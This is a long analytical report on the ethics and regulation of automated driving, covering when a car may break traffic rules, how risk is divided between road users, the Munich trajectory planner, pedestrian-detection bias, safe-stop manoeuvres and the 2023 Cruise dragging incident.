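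Public debate is particularly important for rankings based on blame. In another example from Censi and colleagues, a car must either hit an obstacle in its lane or swerve into an oncoming vehicle. They give avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault priority over avoiding those caused by others, so the car stays in its lane. They regard this ranking as capturing the idea behind RSS. The outcome seems right in this case, but a strict ranking would also make the car accept a severe collision that was someone else's fault to avoid a slight one that was its own. Many people would object to that, and ethical trajectory planning, which compares the risks to each person, is partly an attempt to avoid it.

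Ordinary people also need to understand the rules to debate them. Halder and colleagues cite user studies that cast doubt on how readable temporal-logic formulas are. A developer could publish the ranking in plain language, with examples such as the cyclist, and keep the formulas for the engineers.

### When breaking a rule is justified

*ScenicRules* describes two real cases of cars leaving their lane. In one, a scooter rider fell into the path of a Waymo car, which swerved into the next lane and nearly entered oncoming traffic. In the other, a Tesla drove into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. Most people would probably excuse the first maneuver, but they would excuse the second only if the road was clearly empty.

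Ford has a corporate policy of always following the law, which led its engineers to ask whether the policy applied to automated driving. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel et al., 2022), a collaboration between Ford and Stanford University, addresses that question. Co-author Chris Gerdes, a Stanford engineer, argues in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* that the answer lies in the social contract between road users, as set out in traffic laws and the courts' interpretation of them. Engineers then have to translate existing principles into requirements, without having to invent a moral theory for cars.

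This position is attractive because courts have long dealt with drivers who broke a rule for a good reason, and a company that follows the courts' reasoning is not simply making its own exceptions. It works best in emergencies, such as the fallen scooter rider. It helps less with a slow cyclist, where obeying the law causes only delay and discomfort, and where the law differs between countries.

In its recommendation on traffic rules, the European expert group gave part of the responsibility to policymakers, asking them to consider revising the rules and to investigate when a vehicle might be excused from following them. If legislators write the exception into law, the engineer can put it into the premise of the formula, and crossing the line no longer breaks a rule. The drawback is that changing the law takes time, and cars already encounter these situations every day.

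Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, interviewed 18 experts about such a case. Twelve were from universities and six from industry, and their fields included motion planning, safety, psychology, ethics and law. They first explained what an automated vehicle should consider when it plans a manoeuvre, then watched a video of one behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. Double yellow lines prohibited crossing, the opposite lane was empty, and the passenger had an important meeting to get to. The experts predicted what would happen next and gave their reasons.

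The researchers sorted the reasons into 13 categories, including safety, legal compliance, fairness, efficiency, comfort and local custom. Experts who expected the car to stay behind mostly cited the law and safety. Those who expected it to overtake gave a wider range of reasons, and some thought the passenger would take control and overtake. Several also said that the car *should* overtake, because following for a long time can unsettle the cyclist, frustrate the passenger and disrupt traffic. Only one expert, the group's only legal specialist, said that it should stay behind. One expert pointed out that British law allows drivers to cross the line to pass a cyclist riding below 10 mph (16 km/h).

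Suryana and colleagues derived three guidelines from these answers. Safety always comes first. If strict compliance with the law interferes with comfort, efficiency or environmental quality, the car should do what is practical, as long as safety is fully maintained. Compliance remains the default, and any departure from it must be limited and justified.

The guidelines are sensible but hard to test. Entering the opposite lane always adds some risk, so a car could never cross the line if "fully maintained" meant no added risk. The experts also used safety as an argument on both sides. The evidence is limited too, since the main questions were about what the car would do, and only some experts volunteered what it should do. Cyclists and other members of the public might answer differently.

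Many of the experts' reasons concern more than crashes or legality. They wanted cars to be courteous and predictable, and to avoid manoeuvres that feel threatening. An earlier RAND report by Laura Fraade-Blanar and colleagues used the term "roadmanship" for driving safely, creating no hazards and responding well to hazards that others create. She and her colleagues at Waymo later developed a broader idea, "drivership", which also covers what other road users reasonably expect of a good driver. Crash rates alone can't measure drivership. Waymo's cars have a very good injury record, for example, but some of them have illegally driven past stopped school buses.

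### What the car has to perceive

A formal rule applies to the world as the car's sensors and software represent it. In temporal logic, a rule of the form "premise → conclusion" is satisfied whenever the premise is false. If the ADS fails to detect a cyclist, its monitor will therefore report that the car obeyed every rule about cyclists, even if the car passed 30 centimetres from one. A developer who wants to use such reports as evidence has to check them against an independent record of who was there.

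Smaller errors also matter. In the RSS example with braking at 4 m/s², suppose the car ahead is travelling at 15 m/s and the ADS measures 20. The correct safe distance is about 67 metres, but the ADS will accept 56.5 because it calculates correctly from the wrong speed.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognise that their proof covers only the car's decisions and assumes that the hardware and software work without error, so they treat sensing separately. They propose using at least two independent systems to detect each object, and estimate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to support a target of one death per billion hours. The smaller data requirement depends on the systems failing independently, as it does for the three-sensor car in BMW's framework.

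Justified rule-breaking makes even greater demands on perception. Suppose a car needs 6 seconds in the opposite lane to pass the cyclist, and that it and any oncoming traffic travel at 50 km/h. Together, the two vehicles would cover about 170 metres in that time, so the ADS has to be confident that at least that much road ahead is empty. The developer has to decide how confident the ADS must be. That threshold should depend on the reason for crossing, since a fallen rider justifies more risk than a late passenger, and on who would be hurt if the road were not empty.

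## Dividing risk among the people on the road

A car that overtakes a cyclist while a lorry drives in the next lane has to choose a position between them. If it gives the cyclist more room, it moves closer to the lorry and raises the risk to its own passengers. Every position may be legal and unlikely to lead to a collision, but each divides the risk differently. Lawmakers have mainly written rules for a much rarer case, in which somebody's life is in danger whatever the car does.

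### The clauses on unavoidable harm

The rules come from rule 9 of the German ethics commission's 2017 report. When an accident is unavoidable, rule 9 prohibits distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Those involved in creating a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

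Germany put some of this into law in 2021, in section 1e of its Road Traffic Act. According to Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, the section requires a vehicle's accident-avoidance system to avoid and reduce harm. If the system can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must give human life the highest priority. If every alternative endangers human life, it must not weight people by personal characteristics. The European Commission included the same ban in Annex II of its 2022 regulation and added two clauses.

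| | Rule 9 (2017) | Section 1e (2021) | EU Annex II (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal characteristics | No distinction | No weighting | No weighting |
| Number of people | No offsetting of victims, but programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable | No specific clause | No specific clause |
| People outside the vehicle | Uninvolved people must not be sacrificed | No specific clause | Their lives must not rank below those of people inside |
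| Vulnerability | Not in this rule | No specific clause | The avoidance strategy "should" take it into account |

The EU clause on people outside the vehicle stops a developer from ranking pedestrians below passengers, but not from ranking passengers below pedestrians. The vulnerability clause is weaker than the others, which use "shall". Neither law expressly settles whether a car may steer towards one person to spare three.

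The clauses also appear only in the part of Annex II on critical traffic scenarios. For ordinary driving, the annex requires the ADS to give the highest priority to protecting human life, but it has no clause on dividing risk between people. A developer could therefore argue that the ban on weighting does not apply to a car choosing its position beside a cyclist. That reading would defeat much of the ban's purpose, because the car's position before an emergency helps determine who is in danger once it begins.

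The current consolidated text of the regulation dates from 24 March 2026. It incorporates the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which changed some definitions and added requirements for automated valet parking. The amendment did not change Annex II, so the clauses on unavoidable harm remain as the Commission adopted them in 2022.

### Vulnerability without age

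Two of the EU clauses seem to conflict because vulnerability depends partly on age, which is a personal characteristic. A collision that bruises a 30-year-old may kill an 80-year-old.

A developer can avoid most of the conflict if it defines vulnerability by how a person is travelling. Pedestrians and cyclists of any age count as vulnerable because they have no bodywork around them, and they stop counting as vulnerable when they get into a car. Wheelchair users are a harder case because a wheelchair is a means of travel that also reveals a disability. The autonomous vehicle can still respond to measurable factors, such as the person's speed and lack of protection, without ranking the value of their life.

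How the car uses the information also matters. A careful driver slows down for a small figure at the kerb because children sometimes run out. This uses apparent age to predict movement, and it makes nearly everyone safer. Swerving away from a child and towards an adult uses apparent age to choose between two lives. The EU ban covers "unavoidable alternative risk to human life", so it prohibits the swerve but not slowing down. Engineers can work with this distinction, although it isn't perfectly sharp, since braking hard for a child shifts some risk to the driver behind.

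A harm estimate that ignores age and assumes an average adult understates the danger to an old person. The developer could instead assume that everyone on foot is as fragile as an elderly pedestrian. The car would then protect older people better without having to identify them.

### The trolley problem

The debate about unavoidable harm grew out of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The Moral Machine, an online experiment published in 2018, applied the idea to driverless cars and collected 40 million responses from 233 countries and territories. Participants had to choose whom a car should spare, and they tended to favour larger groups, younger people and people obeying the law.

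Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair make a strong case for taking such dilemmas seriously in their 2025 book, *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*. Accidents are an inherent part of road traffic, and developers can decide in advance how a car will respond to them, so companies will make that decision if the public doesn't. Paulo and Kirchmair accept that real crashes involve far more uncertainty than the thought experiments, but they find the simplification useful because it isolates the moral question, much as a laboratory isolates a physical effect. They would weigh public preferences against established moral theories and use human rights to break ties. On age, both the public and the theories are divided, so the tie-breaker is the right to non-discrimination, which favours equal treatment, as do the German and EU clauses.

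One objection to the Moral Machine is that it forced people to choose whom to spare. In a smaller study by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, participants could also choose to treat everyone equally. With that option, the share who would spare people of higher social status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%, and 61.1% wanted the car to treat all ages equally. The result on saving more lives is disputed. Paulo and Kirchmair report that 81.6% still preferred to save more lives, but Hölzer reads the study's supplementary data as showing that 81.6% chose equal treatment and 17.9% chose to save the larger group. If he is right, the book loses an important part of its evidence that the public wants cars to protect the larger group.

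*The Immoral Machine* (2019) accuses the experiment of "breathtakingly reckless assumptions" about morality, law and what vehicles can decide. Hölzer, who works on driving ethics at Mercedes-Benz, says current systems can't reliably recognise age, gender or social status, and can't always tell how many people are present. Swerving also creates new uncertainties, such as how other drivers will react or whether the car will roll over if it leaves the road. Hölzer therefore argues that cars should brake by default.

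UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, already comes close to this. It allows an evasive manoeuvre only under these conditions:

- The manoeuvre is at least as safe as braking, for the occupants and for other road users.
- It does not cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path.
- It does not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably.

Braking is a sensible default in an emergency because it reduces the force of almost any collision and requires few guesses about the people involved. But it does not settle where a car should drive before an emergency. A fleet that leaves cyclists slightly too little room over millions of passes will eventually injure some who would otherwise have been unharmed, even though no single pass looked like a dilemma.

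This is largely why engineers turned to everyday risk. Maximilian Geisslinger, an engineer at the Technical University of Munich, and his co-authors pointed out in 2021 that a trolley starts on a set course, whereas a car's software calculates every path it considers. So driving straight on is as much a decision as swerving. His colleague Franziska Poszler told European Scientist that traditional ethical theories had led to a "dead end", because in many traffic situations every option violated some principle. A car can use probabilities to compare many options that each carry a little risk.

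### Two paths past a cyclist

The usual measure of risk is expected harm, the probability of a collision multiplied by its severity, which is rated from 0 (no injury) to 1 (the worst possible injury). As an example with invented figures, suppose a car can pass the cyclist on either of two paths.

| Expected harm | Path A, nearer the cyclist | Path B, nearer the lorry |
|---|---|---|
| Car occupant | 0.0002 | 0.0018 |
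| Cyclist | 0.0028 | 0.0016 |
| Total | 0.0030 | 0.0034 |
| Highest for one person | 0.0028 | 0.0018 |

A developer who wants the smallest total picks path A. One who wants to protect the worst-off person picks path B.

Path A has the lower total risk, which over many such passes would mean fewer or milder injuries. But the cyclist bears 93% of that risk, while the manoeuvre mainly benefits the person in the car. Path B raises the total risk by 13% but shifts the larger share to the person in the car. The developer can also compromise by giving the highest individual risk a weight of *w* and the total risk a weight of 1 − *w*, in which case the car switches from A to B when *w* rises above about 0.29.

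Both paths may be unacceptable if the car can stay behind the cyclist. The developer has to decide how much risk is acceptable for overtaking before deciding how to divide it.

### How the Munich planner works

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, combined several such principles in working software. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version in 2023, and the code is open source. The planner repeats these steps as the car drives:

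1. It generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each one creates for every road user.
2. It sorts the paths by whether they are physically possible, free of predicted collisions and below a maximum acceptable risk.
3. It calculates a cost for each path in the best available category.
4. It follows the cheapest path for one time step, then plans again.

A neural network predicts where other people are likely to go, which gives the probability of a collision. To estimate the harm, the planner first calculates how sharply the collision would change each party's speed. For party A in a collision with party B, this is

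Δ*v* = *m*(B) / (*m*(A) + *m*(B)) × √(*v*(A)² + *v*(B)² − 2*v*(A)*v*(B) cos *α*)

where *m* is mass, *v* is speed and *α* is the angle between their directions. Suppose a 1,500 kg car runs into a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, and both are travelling in the same direction with a speed difference of 10 m/s. The cyclist's speed changes by 9.4 m/s and the car's by only 0.6 m/s. The planner converts these figures into a probability of serious injury, using curves fitted to American crash data. It has separate curves for people with and without a vehicle around them, and it deliberately ignores age and gender. It therefore takes account of vulnerability in the way described above, through physics and means of travel.

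The cost of a path's risk is

*J* = *w*(B)*J*(B) + *w*(E)*J*(E) + *w*(M)*J*(M) − *w*(B)*J*(R)

- *J*(B) is the average risk per person, so it favours a small total.
- *J*(E) is the average difference in risk between pairs of people, so it favours equality.
- *J*(M) reflects the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is.
- *J*(R) reduces the weight of people who are responsible for the danger.
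- Each *w* is a weight that the developer chooses.

In ordinary driving, the planner weighs risk against lost time and discomfort, so it will accept a little more risk to save time. When no path meets the limit on acceptable risk, it minimises risk alone.

The third term does not always protect the person at greatest risk. Suppose path A takes the car past the cyclist closely but slowly, with a 0.7% chance of a collision of severity 0.4. Path B leaves more room at a higher speed, with a 0.2% chance of a collision of severity 0.8. The cyclist's expected harm is 0.0028 on path A and 0.0016 on path B, as in the table. But the third term favours path A, because it compares only the severities. The severities are also hundreds of times larger than the risks in the other terms, so the third term can have more influence even when the weights are equal. Geisslinger and colleagues raise the harm to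 a power to compensate for the missing probability, but the developer then has to choose the exponent as well.

Under the fourth term, the planner treats people as responsible if they move into a place they could not legally have reached, so it would give slightly less weight to the safety of a child who runs into the road. German civil law does not hold children under ten liable for accidentally causing a collision with a car, but a planner that ignores age cannot make the same exception. The planner never discounts anyone's risk completely, but a developer would still do better to omit this term for pedestrians than to have the car guess who is to blame.

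### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner through 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios with equal weights, leaving out responsibility. They compared it with a selfish planner, which considered only the risk to its own car. Their planner moved some of the highest risks from vulnerable road users to the car. But in the crashes that occurred, the two planners did similar total harm to people outside the car, and there were few crashes to compare.

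In *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) repeated the experiment with weights from an online survey. The 247 participants whose answers he used were mostly young German men. On average, their answers implied a weight of 53.5% for the smallest total, 34.7% for avoiding the greatest harm and 11.7% for equality. He also tested each principle alone. The table gives the sum of the harm values, each on the scale from 0 to 1, from all simulated crashes.

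| Planner | Own car | Everyone else | Vulnerable road users (included in "everyone else") | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest total | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Greatest harm | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Combination | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| No risk term | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

The biggest improvement came from considering risk at all. Even the selfish planner roughly halved total harm and more than halved harm to other people, presumably because avoiding a collision to reduce the car's own risk also protects whoever the car would have hit.

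Compared with the selfish planner, the combination reduced harm to vulnerable road users by 56% but increased harm to people in other vehicles from 3.16 to 4.23. It also left its own car slightly worse off. The EU clauses don't prohibit shifting harm to people in other vehicles, but a developer should disclose it, because those people did not choose the planner either.

Minimising total risk did almost as well for vulnerable road users as the combined formula, and slightly better overall. That weakens the case for the more complicated formula, at least in these scenarios. Equality alone protected vulnerable road users best, but it added 5.42 to the harm to the autonomous vehicle's occupants and reduced the harm to everyone else by only 0.08 overall. A rule that rewards equal risk can be satisfied by making the safer person less safe. Of the three single principles, considering only the greatest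 possible harm was worst for vulnerable road users, which is a good reason not to ignore probability.

Adding a limit on acceptable risk helped more than adjusting the weights. With a suitable limit, the combined planner's total harm fell from 15.21 to 12.00. In one scenario, the car overtook a slow scooter despite heavy oncoming traffic when there was no limit, but stayed behind the scooter when the limit was added.

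The simulations exaggerate the danger of real traffic. Many scenarios were deliberately difficult, and the other road users followed fixed paths without reacting to the car, so some collisions were impossible to avoid. The results are better evidence of how the principles differ than of how many people each would save.

Kirchmair and Paulo responded to the planner in the same journal with *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023). One criticism in the wider debate is that the planner's principles can conflict. Suryana and colleagues report another, that planners of this kind do not make clear how developers chose the principles or how conflicts between them are resolved. Weighting the principles resolves every conflict numerically but doesn't justify the result.

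*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection. The Munich planner estimates everyone's risk from what the car knows, but other people may know less. For instance, a car that cuts in from another driver's blind spot may know the gap is safe but still surprise the other driver. The paper's planner also estimates how uncertain other people are about what the car will do. When the car weighted its own risk and other people's equally, it waited at a junction where a selfish version turned left in front of approaching traffic.

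Across 683 simulated scenarios, this car accepted 7.5% to 8.7% more risk than the selfish version and reduced the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. A version that considered only other people's risk did worst overall. The simulations used hand-set values for the other drivers' uncertainty, because models that predict it are still at an early stage. The percentages come from the same kind of risk estimate that the planner minimises, so they do not measure reductions in injuries.

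### What a test could verify

A tester who watches a single overtaking manoeuvre probably can't tell which principle the car follows. Geisslinger found that the principles usually produced similar paths, although in some scenarios they led to positions more than 10 metres apart after two seconds. Those scenarios are good candidates for tests.

If the developer has declared a rule, a tester can check whether the software follows it. A planner that minimises total risk should choose path A in the earlier example. The tester can then swap the two people's risks, so that path A gives the occupant 0.0028 and the cyclist 0.0002, while path B gives them 0.0016 and 0.0018. An impartial planner that chose A before should choose A again. If it switches to B, it accepts a higher total risk only when that protects its own occupant, which would be strong evidence that it gives less weight to risks to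 people outside the car than to those inside.

A similar test can check whether personal characteristics affect how the car divides risk. On a closed track, the tester can replace an adult dummy with a child-sized one that moves the same way. The car may slow down more for the child, but it should not steer towards somebody else. This test also suits end-to-end systems, which may have no separate risk figures to swap.

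Neither test can show that the risk estimates are correct. If the cyclist's true risk on each path in the example is more than a third higher than the planner estimates, path B also has the smaller total, and the planner will choose the wrong path even if it follows its declared rule perfectly. No test can show whether minimising the total is the right rule, either. Both paths can arguably satisfy the EU clauses, so the developer has to declare and defend the choice, for example in the kind of risk profile that Menon and Alexander propose.

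### People the car fails to detect

Protecting road users equally depends on perception as well as planning. If the ADS fails to detect a child, the planner leaves the child's risk out of its calculation, even though nobody programmed the car to value children less.

Researchers have found differences in how well detectors recognize different groups of pedestrians, and the evidence is firmer for age than for skin tone. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), Benjamin Wilson, Judy Hoffman and Jamie Morgenstern tested standard detectors on American street images. The detectors were around five percentage points less accurate for pedestrians with darker skin, and neither the time of day nor obstructed views explained the gap. In 2023, Xinyue Li and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors and reported a 19.67-point gap between adults and children and a 7.52-point gap between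 lighter and darker skin. A revised version of their study, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, put the age gap at 20.14 points but no longer listed a skin-tone gap among its main findings.

These studies used research software that works from camera images. Robotaxis often also carry lidar and radar, which measure distance with laser light and radio waves and should depend less on skin colour. They also use newer software, so the published gaps are poor estimates of how today's vehicles perform. Small size is harder to overcome, because a child reflects less of any signal than an adult at the same distance. Hölzer traces unequal detection to such physical limits, to training data with too few examples of some groups, and to how developers optimise and assess their models. An overall detection rate can hide differences between groups.

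The effect on safety depends on how far away the car detects each person. Suppose an ADS reliably detects adults at 25 metres but children only at 18 metres, reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². By the formula used for the hidden crossing, it can stop for an adult from about 52 km/h but for a child only from about 43 km/h. If it drives at 52 km/h, it will hit the child at about 33 km/h. The developer has to improve the detection of children or limit the car to 43 km/h wherever a child might appear.

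A suitable requirement would state, for every group and each permitted speed, the maximum rate at which the ADS may fail to detect a person early enough to stop. This is better than requiring equal detection rates, which a developer could achieve by making the ADS worse at detecting adults. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the developer needs about 3,000 independent encounters without a failure. Testing two age groups and two ranges of skin tone, by day and by night, gives eight combinations, which together require about 24,000 encounters. The developer needs to label the test data by age and skin tone, even though the car must not use either to choose between people.

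The European Commission's 2026 rules for valet parking contain a simple version of such a requirement. The manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object", meaning the smallest vulnerable road user that the parking system can detect and react to. Testers place this object around the parked car, behind curves and on ramps, and the car must stop or stay still until they remove it. The rule can protect small children without requiring the car to recognise anyone's age.

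However, the manufacturer chooses the size, and specifying size alone does not account for poor contrast or darkness. The rule also applies only to parking at up to 30 km/h. For public roads, a regulator could set the size itself, perhaps that of a crouching toddler, and repeat the test at night with dark clothing and a range of skin tones.

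## Designing the safe stop

A car that can no longer detect people reliably, because a sensor has failed or fog has set in, should not keep driving. People expect a driverless car to find somewhere to stop, as a human driver would, without hurting anyone. Engineers call the stopping manoeuvre a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) and its intended end state a minimal risk condition (MRC). The European Commission's 2022 regulation defines an MRC as a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash". *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, adds "or other loss", which could cover the harm done when the stopped car blocks an ambulance.

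### Turning the duty into a manoeuvre

A developer has to decide when the car should stop, where, how hard it should brake, how it should warn people, and what must happen before it moves again. Annex II of the EU regulation addresses all five in a few short clauses.

The car must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre when it reaches the edge of its operational design domain (ODD) or when a failure prevents it from driving. It must aim to perform one after an accident, and passengers must have a way to request one. The car must also anticipate leaving its ODD. For example, a car that cannot drive in snow should leave the motorway before the snow gets heavy, while it still has a choice of places to stop. Unnecessary stops also cause problems. Under the European Commission's 2026 rules for valet parking, a car may carry on if a brief positioning error made it seem to have left its ODD when it had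 not.

The car must stop in the "safest possible place", given the surrounding traffic and the road. China's national standard, GB 44721:2026, sets more specific rules for each level of automation, according to GlobalAutoRegs. At Level 4, where nobody has to be ready to take over, the car stops in a safe area, at the roadside or in its current lane, depending on how severe the failure is. At Level 3, where a person must be ready to take over, the car must be able to change lanes to reach the roadside. It may stop in its own lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. The standard applies only to new vehicle types at first, and to all types from July 2028.

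ISO 23793-1, published in 2024, provides a framework for MRMs and covers the two simplest kinds. In a straight stop, the car brakes without steering, which may be all it can do after a serious failure. On a bend, this can take it into the next lane or off the road. In an in-lane stop, the car keeps following its lane as it brakes. iTeh Standards, which sells the text, lists carmakers working at Levels 3 to 5, test laboratories and regulators among the intended users.

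Under the EU regulation, the car should aim for a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s², about half of what most cars can manage on a dry road. Stopping from 100 km/h at that rate takes 6.9 seconds and 96 metres. The limit mainly protects the people behind. Suppose a driver follows one second behind at the same speed and takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the ADS brakes at 4 m/s², the driver can avoid a collision by braking at 4.7 m/s². If the ADS brakes at 8 m/s², the driver would need about 11 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver.

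But a car that has lost its cameras travels those 96 metres with poor information about what is ahead, so a gentler stop shifts some risk from the driver behind to anyone in front. The regulation allows harder braking after a "severe" failure but doesn't define the word. A tester therefore needs the developer to list the failures that justify harder braking.

In vehicles with standing passengers, the same annex limits acceleration and braking in ordinary driving to 2.4 m/s² unless traffic rules specify otherwise. It allows exceptions for emergencies, but merely reaching the edge of its ODD gives a shuttle little reason to brake hard enough to knock passengers over. Braking at 2.4 m/s², the shuttle needs 40 metres to stop from 50 km/h, compared with 24 metres at 4 m/s².

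The car has to signal its intention to passengers and other road users, for example with hazard lights. It may then leave the MRC only after self-checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. China is stricter at Level 3, where the ADS can start again only after somebody has restarted the powertrain. The EU regulation also lets an on-board or remote operator ask a stopped car to move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h.

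*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona et al., 2024), the Commission's guide for manufacturers and approval authorities, offers no guidance on the minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) clauses. Each manufacturer therefore has to work out what "safest possible place" means, and each authority has to judge whether the answer is good enough.

### In the lane, on the shoulder or further on

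The three usual stopping places put different people at risk.

| Stopping place | Main advantage | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Current lane | Needs the least driving, so it suits a car that can barely see or steer | The car's passengers, and drivers coming up behind |
| Shoulder or roadside | Clears the traffic lane | People beside the car as it moves across; later, passengers who get out, recovery crews, and cyclists if the car blocks their lane |
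| Parking place | Gets the car out of everyone's way | Everyone the impaired car passes on the way there |

Stopping in the lane can be the worst choice on a fast road, even though it looks cautious. A driver who approaches at 100 km/h, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 106 metres to stop. If the autonomous vehicle has stopped just beyond a bend and the driver first sees it from 80 metres away, they will hit it at about 64 km/h.

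How long the car stands in a place matters as much as where it stops. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of somebody running into a car standing in the lane is 1 in 100,000 per minute, and the chance of the impaired car hitting somebody while driving is 1 in 20,000 per kilometre. If a recovery crew arrives after 20 minutes, stopping in the lane carries a risk of 1 in 5,000, the same as driving on for 4 kilometres. If the crew takes two hours, stopping in the lane carries the same risk as driving on for 24 kilometres. The best stopping place therefore depends partly on how quickly the company's recovery crew can reach the car.

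Even when stopping and driving on carry the same total risk, they endanger different people. A rear-end collision would mostly harm people in vehicles, whereas an impaired car that drives on through a town might hit a pedestrian who has no part in the trip.

The right place to stop depends on the failure. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions for different degrees of degradation, and the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) bases the choice on the vehicle's surroundings and condition. A developer can make such a hierarchy testable by listing the failures and the best kind of stopping place the car can still reach after each one. The tester then triggers a failure at various points on a route. A car that has lost one of several cameras fails the test if it stops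 in a live lane 50 metres before an empty lay-by.

### Why the UN rules say "mitigated"

Regulators have had trouble naming the safe stop. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated driving* (2020), UN experts chose "minimal" over "minimum" in 2020 because the manoeuvre responds to road conditions and the best available solution. A car can fail in the middle lane of a motorway with no good solution available. "Minimal" still suggests that little risk remains, although the term only describes a car that has stopped. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) found the term "minimal risk condition" (MRC) ambiguous in SAE J3016, which defines the levels of automation. In that document, an MRC is basically where a vehicle stops, and what it does while stopped, when a trip cannot or should not continue.

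The 2026 UN rules use "mitigated risk condition" instead. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* records that a proposal late in the drafting replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one annex with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The new name implies only that stopping leaves less risk than carrying on. This describes a car standing in a motorway lane more fairly, and makes it harder for a manufacturer to argue that any stop is by definition as safe as possible.

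The rules specify when a vehicle must reach an MRC, but not how it gets there or where it ends up. Under proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, and possibly its hazard lights. Examples include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot. In April 2026, experts had recommended leaving out an explanation of end states because they had not fully explored how different types of ADS feature would handle the fallback (GlobalAutoRegs). Canada proposed in September requiring the ADS to select an MRC as well as try to reach it. Testers could then compare the car's choice with the alternatives it had.

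Leaving the end state open is reasonable, since any fixed answer would be wrong on some roads, but the reporting requirements are weak. SAE, the engineering body that publishes J3016, noted in April that the text requires no report when a vehicle reaches an MRC in an unsafe location, a term the regulation does not define, or when conflicts occur during the MRC (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). In July, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafters removed the chosen stop location from the guidance on failures to reach an MRC and postponed the question of what to do when that location contributes to a collision. A car that stops across the exit of a fire station would therefore not count as having failed to reach an MRC under that guidance.

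Consumer Reports wants American crash and incident reports to state whether the automated driving system initiated a minimal risk condition and whether remote staff were involved. A regulator could then find the bad stops that involved collisions, but not the bad stops that only blocked the road.

### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

The most serious known failure of a safe stop involved Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. The published speeds and distances allow a rough timeline of what happened in San Francisco that evening:

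1. **Before the impact.** A Cruise car and a human-driven car in the lane to its left set off from a traffic light. A woman was crossing the street ahead of them against the signal. The human-driven car hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, and its driver fled.
2. **Second 0.** The Cruise car braked too late and hit her at about 19 mph (30 km/h).
3. **Seconds 1 to 2.** The car came to a stop with the woman underneath it. The ADS had registered a collision but classified it as a side impact.
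4. **The next two to four seconds.** After a side impact of this kind, the ADS was designed to pull over out of traffic. The car drove forward about 20 feet (6 metres), reached about 7 mph (11 km/h) and dragged the woman along the road.
5. **The final stop.** The car halted on top of her, and firefighters had to free her. She survived with severe injuries.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to analyse the crash, found that one of the car's side cameras could see the woman's legs throughout. The ADS briefly detected them but did not keep track of her. Pulling over made her serious injury worse, though it is a sensible response when another car has scraped the side of a robotaxi, because it clears the lane and protects the passengers. Koopman also concluded from the seconds before the impact that an ADS has to recognise and respond to a mishap near it. A careful driver who saw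 someone stranded in the next lane would probably have slowed down.

Cruise then failed to disclose what had happened. The next day, its staff met regulators and played them a video of the crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported that staff knew about the dragging but relied on the video to show it instead of pointing it out, and that connection problems may have kept some officials from seeing that part. The company's first written reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and another $500,000 to settle a criminal charge over a false report.

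In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software so that they would stay still after such a collision. The company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have had between 3 and 27 of these collisions over the distance Waymo's fleet had driven by June 2026. Road testing before release would probably not reveal such a rare fault, so developers have to find it by considering what would happen if a car pulled over with a person under it.

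#### Would the EU rule have prevented it?

Under the EU regulation, after an accident the ADS "shall aim to stop" the vehicle and aim to perform an MRM to reach an MRC. The Cruise car stopped and then tried to reach a safer place. Read literally, the clause allows that sequence and might even encourage it, because an MRM has to end in the safest possible place. Dragging someone along the road surely cannot be part of minimising risk, and a sensible authority would say so. But that interpretation does not give engineers a testable requirement, and the ADS did not recognise that anyone was there.

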